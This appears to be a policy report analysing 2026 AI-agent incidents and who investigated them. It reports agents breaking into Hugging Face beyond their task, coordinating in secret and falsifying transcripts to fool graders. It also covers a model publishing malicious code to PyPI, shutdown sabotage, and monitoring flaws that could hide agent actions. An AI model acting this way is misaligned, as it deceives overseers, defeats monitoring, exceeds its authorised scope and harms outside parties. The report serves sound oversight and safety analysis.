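OpenAI classes the Hugging Face incident as reward hacking, which it describes as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models. It treats the models' persistence and their messages to one another as aggravating factors. The classification fits the agents' shared goal of passing tasks that many of them could not solve honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

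The label fits less well where agents damaged their own chances to help others, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do. Wijk and colleagues found agents that agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run early for a test, writing "Sacrifice rational."

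OpenAI could reply that the agent thought it had little to lose. It had already seen its flag illegitimately and expected the grader to fail it for that. Both readings fit what the agent wrote, but one suggests the cause was training that rewarded high scores however the model got them, while the other suggests it was training that taught agents to collaborate. OpenAI gives collaboration training as the likely origin of the improvised message boards.

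Whether Mythos 5 was reward hacking depends on what solution the exercise's designers intended. According to a document in the exercise, one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. Publishing malicious code under that name was a plausible solution, and Anthropic does not know whether the designers intended it. If they did, the model was not cheating, because it had found the right answer, though it carried it out on the real registry. But Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some of its models are more prone than others to break out of a sandbox. A judge who classifies incidents by cause might therefore call this one reward hacking even if the behaviour itself was not cheating.

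Judges can disagree about deception because they have different victims in mind. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores deception by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as an attempt to mislead another agent with untrue information. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done, which addresses METR's criterion. But Mythos 5 published malicious code under a name that its target expected to be harmless, which looks like deception under the broader definition.

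OpenAI reports little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, but this claim covers only OpenAI's own reviewers. The agent that submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description was misleading anyone at Hugging Face who might read it.

The agents' motives also leave room for disagreement about whether they had goals beyond the task. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour for joining. The tags overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully:

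- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group.

Credentials were useful for learning about the scorer, so agents could have sought them without having a separate goal of gaining access. It would be stronger evidence of such a goal if agents kept gathering access after it had stopped being useful for their tasks. One agent, a main organiser on the message board, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's targets. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, which suggests that it was still trying to pass the test. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

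Misconfiguration is the easiest label to apply, but it explains the least about a model. The OECD's monitor attributes the Anthropic incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A closed connection would have prevented them, but the open connection cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5 held back in every re-run at the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. In OpenAI's case, agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service, which correct settings alone might not have stopped.

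### Anthropic's argument that nothing was categorically new

Anthropic concludes that its incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but "do not represent categorically new failure modes". Its argument has four premises, of which it states the first three and relies on the last:

1. Biased reasoning and recklessness account for the misaligned behaviour in the incidents.
2. Earlier Claude models had already shown milder forms of both.
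3. The incidents involved no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.
4. A more severe case of a known failure is still the same kind of failure.

Anthropic gives two earlier examples. Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials. These examples support the claim that Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before, but not that the cause was the same.

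Anthropic's own measurements give some reason to doubt a common cause. Almost a fifth of the Mythos 5 training episodes that it flagged for biased reasoning involved invented excuses for giving up, whereas in the PyPI incident the model invented reasons to carry on. Both are ways of arguing towards a convenient conclusion, but fixing one could worsen the other, because a model that learns to stop more readily may also learn to make excuses for stopping.

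Models with similar rates of the mild form can differ widely on the severe form. Late in training, Anthropic's classifier flagged the mild form in 2.6% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.5% for Claude Mythos 5.1. On a separate test of severe biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Opus 4.6 was among the worst models, averaging roughly 5, while Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6. The models trained on different tasks, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to what happened in the Mythos 5 incident.

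The severe form alone doesn't explain the danger. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on that test, better than several older models, yet in the simulated capture-the-flag exercise it took severely harmful actions in about four times as many runs as Opus 4.6. The scenarios differed, and a more capable model may be better at turning bad reasoning into action. Still, if a model with less biased reasoning does far more harm, biased reasoning explains at most part of the danger, and recklessness or capability must explain the rest.

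Anthropic defines recklessness broadly enough to cover everything from looking for a password to attacking a public software registry. OpenAI applies the term "reward hacking" just as broadly, both to copying a reference answer and to breaking into another company. Categories this broad fit almost any incident in which an agent was trying to complete its task, so we learn little from finding that an incident fits one. A category becomes useful if people can use it to make predictions they can check, such as which models will repeat the behaviour or whether a particular change in training will reduce it.

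It also matters who knew about the pattern and how much they knew. Anthropic had described examples of biased reasoning, but it did not know how common they were or how serious they could become. Until it investigated these incidents, it had not been tracking the behaviour closely or measuring it across training runs, and its pre-release audits did not warn of misbehaviour this severe. At OpenAI, some staff knew about unauthorised coordination before July, but almost nobody outside the company did. METR and Redwood could not say whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, because that question was outside their agreed scope.

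The amount of damage is a poor guide to whether an incident differs in kind from earlier ones, because it depends partly on luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies, which run new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. If ordinary developers had installed it, the damage could have been much worse, but the model's behaviour would have been the same.

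A better criterion is whether the severe case gets past safeguards that are good enough for mild ones. METR grades the incidents in its catalogue on this principle, using four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. This criterion gives some reason to treat Mythos 5's behaviour as different, because its excuses would also have misled the monitor that read its reasoning. But Anthropic's other safeguards would have caught the behaviour, and a failure that ordinary safeguards can stop does not obviously need its own category.

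The case for calling the Hugging Face attack new is stronger. Agents coordinated and tampered with records to fool the grader they expected, so the attack would not pass Anthropic's test for a familiar failure. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A safeguard that monitors one agent at a time could miss a plan divided among hundreds of agents.

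OpenAI's technical report in effect treats the incident as both familiar and new. Its chapter on alignment presents the incident as reward hacking, while its chapter on security calls it "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". These descriptions are compatible, since a known type of failure can lead to a new form of attack. But a company preparing its defences needs to know about the new form, which the term "reward hacking" does not describe.

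Calling a failure familiar helps a developer argue that it already has the remedy. Anthropic says that current training approaches can probably address these failures, a claim that would be harder to believe if the failures were entirely new. But a developer that already knew about the behaviour has to explain why it released a model prone to it, and an injured party could argue that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic also called the incidents serious and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Anthropic's interest in how the incidents are classified is a reason to want another judge, but it does not show that the company's conclusion is wrong.

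Anthropic's view also has a good case behind it. The transcripts support its claim that each model worked alone and was still trying to solve its exercise. Extra training on accepting impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning in a copy of Mythos 5, and newer production models score better even though Anthropic had not targeted the behaviour by name. Both results are what one would expect if the severe failures respond to familiar remedies. The evidence therefore shows that the behaviour fits a known pattern and gives some support for the remedy, but it does not prove a common cause. Anthropic would have done better to say that it had seen this kind of behaviour before and did not know whether it had the same origin.

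### Whether independent judges would agree

Anthropic had good reason to change its classification between July and September, because it had run new experiments. But one company reached two answers in six weeks, so readers should want to know how often separate judges would agree.

METR's catalogue is the most systematic collection of such cases. It contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, and METR first assembled it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The incidents come from three sources:

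- METR's own capability evaluations supplied 18. METR chose the most interesting after a quick review that had turned up more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating.
- Public documents supplied 24. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies that took part in METR's assessment supplied two anonymously.

METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

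These figures describe this collection of incidents, not AI agents in general. Anthropic's system cards supplied almost half of the cases, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. A single model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card, and its scores could be consistent but still too lenient. METR publishes its rubric, prompts and scores, so others could repeat the exercise with a different grader.

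The OECD's monitor does not provide the kind of second opinion needed, because its entry on Anthropic gives a single software-generated reading with nothing to compare it with. The entry also lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were attacking computers. A mistake like that would matter to anyone using the monitor to count attacks by agents.

There appears to be no published study of how often independent judges agree on why an AI agent misbehaved. Aviation has had such studies for decades. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts the human causes of accidents into categories that run from a pilot's errors to the decisions of senior management. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

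κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wiegmann and Shappell, who developed the system, reported a kappa of 0.71 in *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001). Li and Harris applied it to 523 military accidents in *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels* (2006) and found kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 depending on the category, so trained judges with a shared manual can agree well on some causes and only moderately on others.

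Correcting for chance would be especially important for AI incidents, because a few broad labels dominate. Two judges who each call 90% of incidents reward hacking would agree on 82% of cases by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only about 0.17.

A useful study would settle its definitions first, then give several judges the same full transcripts and ask them about behaviour and cause separately. The definitions would need testing, because Wijk and colleagues' estimate of how many agents were interested in altering their transcripts depended heavily on the wording of the criteria. Judges who disagreed that much about one behaviour would probably disagree about its cause too.

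### Two lessons in over-reading behaviour

A label can also imply more about a model's mind than its behaviour supports. Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, made this criticism of research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

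The paper finds four similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. One example is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out software) and lied about being blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. In another case, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model may have just played badly. This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

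The paper also distinguishes propensity from capability, which is whether a model can do something at all. An experiment that puts heavy pressure on a model and closes off the harmless options may show that the model can blackmail somebody, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, ran an experiment in which models had to complete a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to stop. They argue that nobody would consider a model a threat to humanity if conflicting instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts.

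Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested that explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade responded with a wider set of tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They reported that wording had a large effect, but several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to.

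Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all of it. The rest doesn't show that the models wanted to survive, because a model too intent on finishing its problems would do the same thing. The behaviour matches what people fear from self-preservation, but it may have a different cause. The cause affects the remedy, though an operator who needs to turn a model off has a problem in either case.

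The criticism of contrived experiments applies less to the incidents of 2026, because nobody wrote a scenario to lead OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face and the harm was real. The criticism of careless language still applies fully. Anthropic's July statement that Claude had believed it was in a simulation also read too much into what a model had written, though this mistake made the model look better. "Recklessness" and "biased reasoning" are also borrowed from descriptions of people, but Anthropic's use of them is easier to defend because it defined the terms and compared the models' behaviour under different conditions.

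Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a striking example also say how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. This advice fits the agents that sacrificed their own runs, because their messages are as memorable as Washoe's "water bird" and AI tools selected many of the anecdotes that the investigators saw. Wijk and colleagues report "a number of cases" without giving a total or a rate, so the examples show that some agents did this, but not how likely such agents are to do it.

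## What outside investigators can establish, and what makes them independent

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning only because OpenAI let them into its offices, which is more access than most outsiders get. What outsiders can establish depends on which records they can reach, and how reliable their findings are depends partly on how much influence the developer had over the work. Greater access often comes with less independence, because a developer that opens its records can attach conditions.

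### Outsiders with their own records

An organisation that an agent has attacked can study its own evidence without anyone's permission. Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack shows what the intruder did and when, and no developer had a say in it. Identifying the intruder was harder. Hugging Face's evidence included the hostname of OpenAI's package service, but the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI only after OpenAI had searched its agents' files.

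The agents' motive was even harder to establish. Hugging Face thought they wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the motives of 100 of the agents, and the tags showed that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the test's grader or get its source code, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, because an intruder looking for answers would search many of the same files as one looking for clues about the grader. Investigators could distinguish the two only by reading the agents' reasoning.

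An affected organisation also has to notice that something has happened. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed, so their logs were of no use until Anthropic contacted them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed to investigate Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project because it had run the test. It had the transcripts and could run the model again under different conditions, and readers could then compare its analysis with Anthropic's. But AISI was also judging the consequences of its own choices about the test, so it had a stake in the incident even though it was independent of Anthropic.

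### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. They would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed much narrower terms with OpenAI, limited to seven questions:

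1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, for testing only, or never meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

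The first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh is a fair question, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in an answer that attributed part of the cause to a test other people had designed. The investigators found that ExploitGym's many impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. They also pointed to things OpenAI controlled, such as launching tens of thousands of agents at once and letting some of them run for days.

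OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained that access earlier. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory and wiped the earlier messages.

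Under these limits, the investigators could not examine the message boards that agents had built during training since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The investigation's questions did not cover the decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue, perhaps the most important human decision in the affair, even though it fell within the dates under review.

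The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, obtained about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible.

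METR and Redwood took no fee, but OpenAI gave them computing credits that they valued at roughly $400,000. They spent the credits on the investigation, so they made no profit, but the credits did affect their method because they were for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI also gave other help that it could have withheld. It raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and let them use a version without the cyber classifiers that had been interfering with their analysis.

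Under the publication terms, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, although OpenAI had drawn on their work in writing it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

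At the top of the public version, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This is a useful safeguard, because OpenAI could not have removed material important to those conclusions without readers learning of it. But it covers only the conclusions the investigators were allowed to reach. They note, for instance, that OpenAI removed some context about how the internal research model was trained and used. That context could matter a great deal to somebody asking where the behaviour came from, even if it doesn't matter to the seven questions.

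### What the investigators found

The main finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Each flag in ExploitGym is a code computed from details of the task and a secret value. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that the secret value was probably the public default. Another agent later attacked its target, extracted the real flag, and found that it matched the computed one. From then on, agents could compute the flag for any task without attacking anything.

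The agents did not simply submit the flags they had computed, because they wrongly expected the grader to check their method too. Agents that had already seen their computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected this check to find the flag too early in the record. So the agents wanted to stage a convincing break-in, and the poisoned ones also wanted to hide the evidence that they had known the answer all along.

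Much of the activity on the board before the attack went into three ways of doing this: swapping the target for an easier one, altering transcripts and logs, and tampering with the grading. The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the grader worked.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent looking for Hugging Face credentials found two that worked, exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data. By about 16:00, another agent was running its own code on the company's systems. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% over the course of the day. (The 58% in an earlier section is the share of all the agents that used the board at any time that week.)

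The 60% figure understates the evidence for this motive. The investigators warn that the two main motives were often hard to separate. But many agents already had a way to compute their flags or were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to break into another company just to steal answers.

The transcripts also show that agents generally knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board whether it could use a hacked email account to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people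 to get into a system, and the first agent appears to have obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset, so its limits evidently did not rule out breaking into a company's servers.

None of the agents tried to alert a human. The few that considered it concluded that it was not their job or that they had no obvious way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were a proper authority.

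The message board had a good deal of power over what agents did, though nobody had authorised this. Agents assigned one another work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared files. The organiser PHASEONE sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted keys for this, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

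The investigators also described the prompt, which OpenAI had not published. It clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability, with a warning that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. The agents were therefore breaking an explicit rule, which matters for classifying the incident.

Other questions remained open because the investigators could see only part of what had happened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. The answer is probably in OpenAI's infrastructure logs, which they could not search. Knowing it would help settle whether the attack faded because the agents stopped pursuing it or because something happened to shut most of them down.

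### How the findings changed between visits

OpenAI originally offered the investigators a two-day visit. They received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day, 31 July. The draft they submitted the next evening said they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how much was missing.

On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said they would go ahead with what they had if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for two more days to work on the existing sets. The second visit gave them a better picture of the agents' reasoning, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. In their next draft, they warned that they had probably seen only a minority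 of the activity related to the attack.

OpenAI confirmed the gap and supplied the broader set of transcripts for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of the tool records in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also used the broader set to work out the order of the agents' larger projects.

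If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public report would have been shorter and would not have mentioned falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation when nobody could have forced it to. The investigators' freedom to publish a warning about the data probably also helped. If OpenAI had refused a request for more transcripts, the investigators would have reported that the evidence was incomplete. An investigator without that freedom would have had much less leverage.

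### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and normally looks for problems before they cause an incident. METR and Redwood had already begun a trial of this at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with their first two visits about Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and did not let the devices they used leave its premises.

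The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to get around security limits and use all of a user's permissions. Neither problem would necessarily have shown up in transcripts of past incidents. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

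Although this access was deeper than in the Hugging Face investigation, the public learned less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, more than two months after the trial ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. The same organisations therefore worked at OpenAI under two different sets of publication rules, in some of the same weeks. Saying only that METR had "access" to OpenAI would hide this difference.

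METR's agreement with Anthropic provides for a longer investigation of that company's incidents, lasting eight weeks with an option to extend, and for wider access than METR had in the Hugging Face case. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to find its fourth incident before METR had reported anything, which shows that an outsider's request can expose a gap by making the developer check what it has.

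In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise. They differ considerably:

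- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether models do so in tests or have tried to in internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
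- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's role looks closer to technical consultancy than to outside assessment. The blog also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing a sale that size suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to assess a possible buyer.

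Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they may speak to. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest too, but anyone can check its objection against the published terms. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, and an employee would not normally need approval for every colleague they wanted to talk to.

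OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says norms for this kind of work do not exist yet. Some restrictions are easy to defend, since a researcher who has seen a developer's training methods could later work for a competitor. A more basic problem is that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Employee-level access would be particularly useful for checking this, because the evidence is likely to be in internal messages and meetings rather than in a set of transcripts.

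### The parts of independence

An investigator can be more independent in some respects than in others, so it is useful to ask who chooses the questions, who controls access, who pays, who decides what to publish, and whether the investigator needs its relationship with the developer to continue. The ratings below are rough judgements. "Strong" means the developer had little influence on that point, and "weak" means it had a lot.

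| Investigation | Questions | Access | Money | Publication | Need for the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, on the attack it suffered | Strong: its own | Strong for its own evidence, but no transcripts | Strong: paid its own costs | Strong: its own decision | Fairly strong: OpenAI is a customer |
| AISI, on its own test of Mythos 5 | Strong: its own | Fairly strong: its own transcripts, but Anthropic's model | Strong: a government body | Fairly strong: published its own account | Fairly weak: needs developers to supply models |
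| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | Fairly weak: mostly METR's questions, but OpenAI's dates and limits | Weak: OpenAI supplied the data | Fairly strong: no fee, but free computing | Fairly weak: OpenAI could redact, but they could say if it mattered | Weak: needs future invitations |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring trial | Fairly weak: one system | Fairly weak: deep, but under escort | Fairly strong: METR's policy is to take no fee | Weak: summary only, no right to disclose redactions | Weak: needs future invitations |
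| Apollo, November agreement | Fairly weak: four agreed claims | Weak: OpenAI may withhold data and chooses the staff | Unclear: OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Fairly strong: two reports, and no redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Weak: a short first phase |

The most independent investigators either could see only their own side of an incident or had helped to create it. Those with access to the developer's internal information were weaker on almost every other point. No investigator in the table combined full access with free choice of questions and the right to publish.

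A weak rating affects some findings more than others. Control over questions and access mostly determines what a report leaves out. If Wijk and colleagues say that an agent wrote a particular sentence, OpenAI's choice of dates gives no reason to doubt it. But readers can't infer anything about OpenAI's safeguards from the lack of criticism in the report, because the investigators were not allowed to assess them. Money and the need for future access are harder to correct for, since they could influence how an investigator words the findings that do appear.

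Payment is also a crude test of independence. METR and Redwood took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but depended on OpenAI for data, computing and permission to return. A paid auditor with a fixed contract, a free choice of records and an unconditional right to publish could be more independent than an unpaid investigator who depends on the developer for access.

### Whether the need for access affects the findings

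A reader could believe everything METR and Redwood published and still not consider their work independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the transcripts and the model that read most of them, and could remove anything that was not public. It could also decline to invite the same investigators again, and those who hope to return may soften their wording without any threat or request. OpenAI also gains credibility from their involvement. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said the two organisations would publish an "independent report", but OpenAI had not given them the powers that the word suggests.

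The investigators admit part of this in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

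The investigators published several findings that were awkward for OpenAI, which is good evidence that they were not mainly trying to please their host. They reported that the first transcripts it gave them covered only a minority of the relevant activity, that agents had falsified some of its records, and that the motive was more complicated than cheating by stealing answers. They would have had easy excuses to leave these findings out, such as a lack of time.

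But the line between substance and presentation is less clear than the footnote implies. Most people will read only the opening pages of a 91-page report, so decisions about emphasis affect what they believe. The investigators also call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They may be right, and they had good reason to be grateful for the extra visits, but their wish for future access could influence this kind of judgement, so it deserves less weight than their findings about the agents. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by letting another organisation compare the private and public reports and say whether the changes altered the overall impression.

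Outside investigators also depend on employees, who can tell them which records exist and which to ask for. Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three said they believed the real reason was their safety advocacy. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

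People outside the company cannot tell who is right. But all three had been closely involved in the METR and Redwood investigation, and whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Balesni later said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

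Apollo's agreement deals with part of this problem. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This gives OpenAI some control over what its staff reveal. However, if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

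## Who has the legal power to demand reports and investigate

If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, but it can't make the company answer. Public authorities sometimes can, and they may have the power to require a developer to report an incident, to decide whether an event legally counts as a reportable incident, to compel records and testimony, or to impose a remedy such as a fine or a court order.

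An authority can have one of these powers without the others. For example, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face attack, although state officials had said that California's AI law did not require the company to report it.

| Power | European Union | US states | US federal government | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a report | Yes, under the AI Act | California now; New York and Illinois from 2027 | No law clearly does so | Mainly from the organisation that suffered the breach |
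| Decide whether the definition applies | The developer first, then the AI Office and the courts | The developer first, then state officials and the courts | The developer, under voluntary guidance | No definition aimed at AI developers |
| Compel records and testimony | The AI Office | Attorneys general | The Federal Trade Commission, congressional committees and the courts | Parliamentary committees, regulators and the courts |
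| Impose a remedy | The Commission, subject to the courts | Courts, if an attorney general sues | Agencies and courts, under general laws | Regulators and courts, under general laws |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. A provider can breach the duty to assess and reduce risks without having had a reportable incident.

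The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

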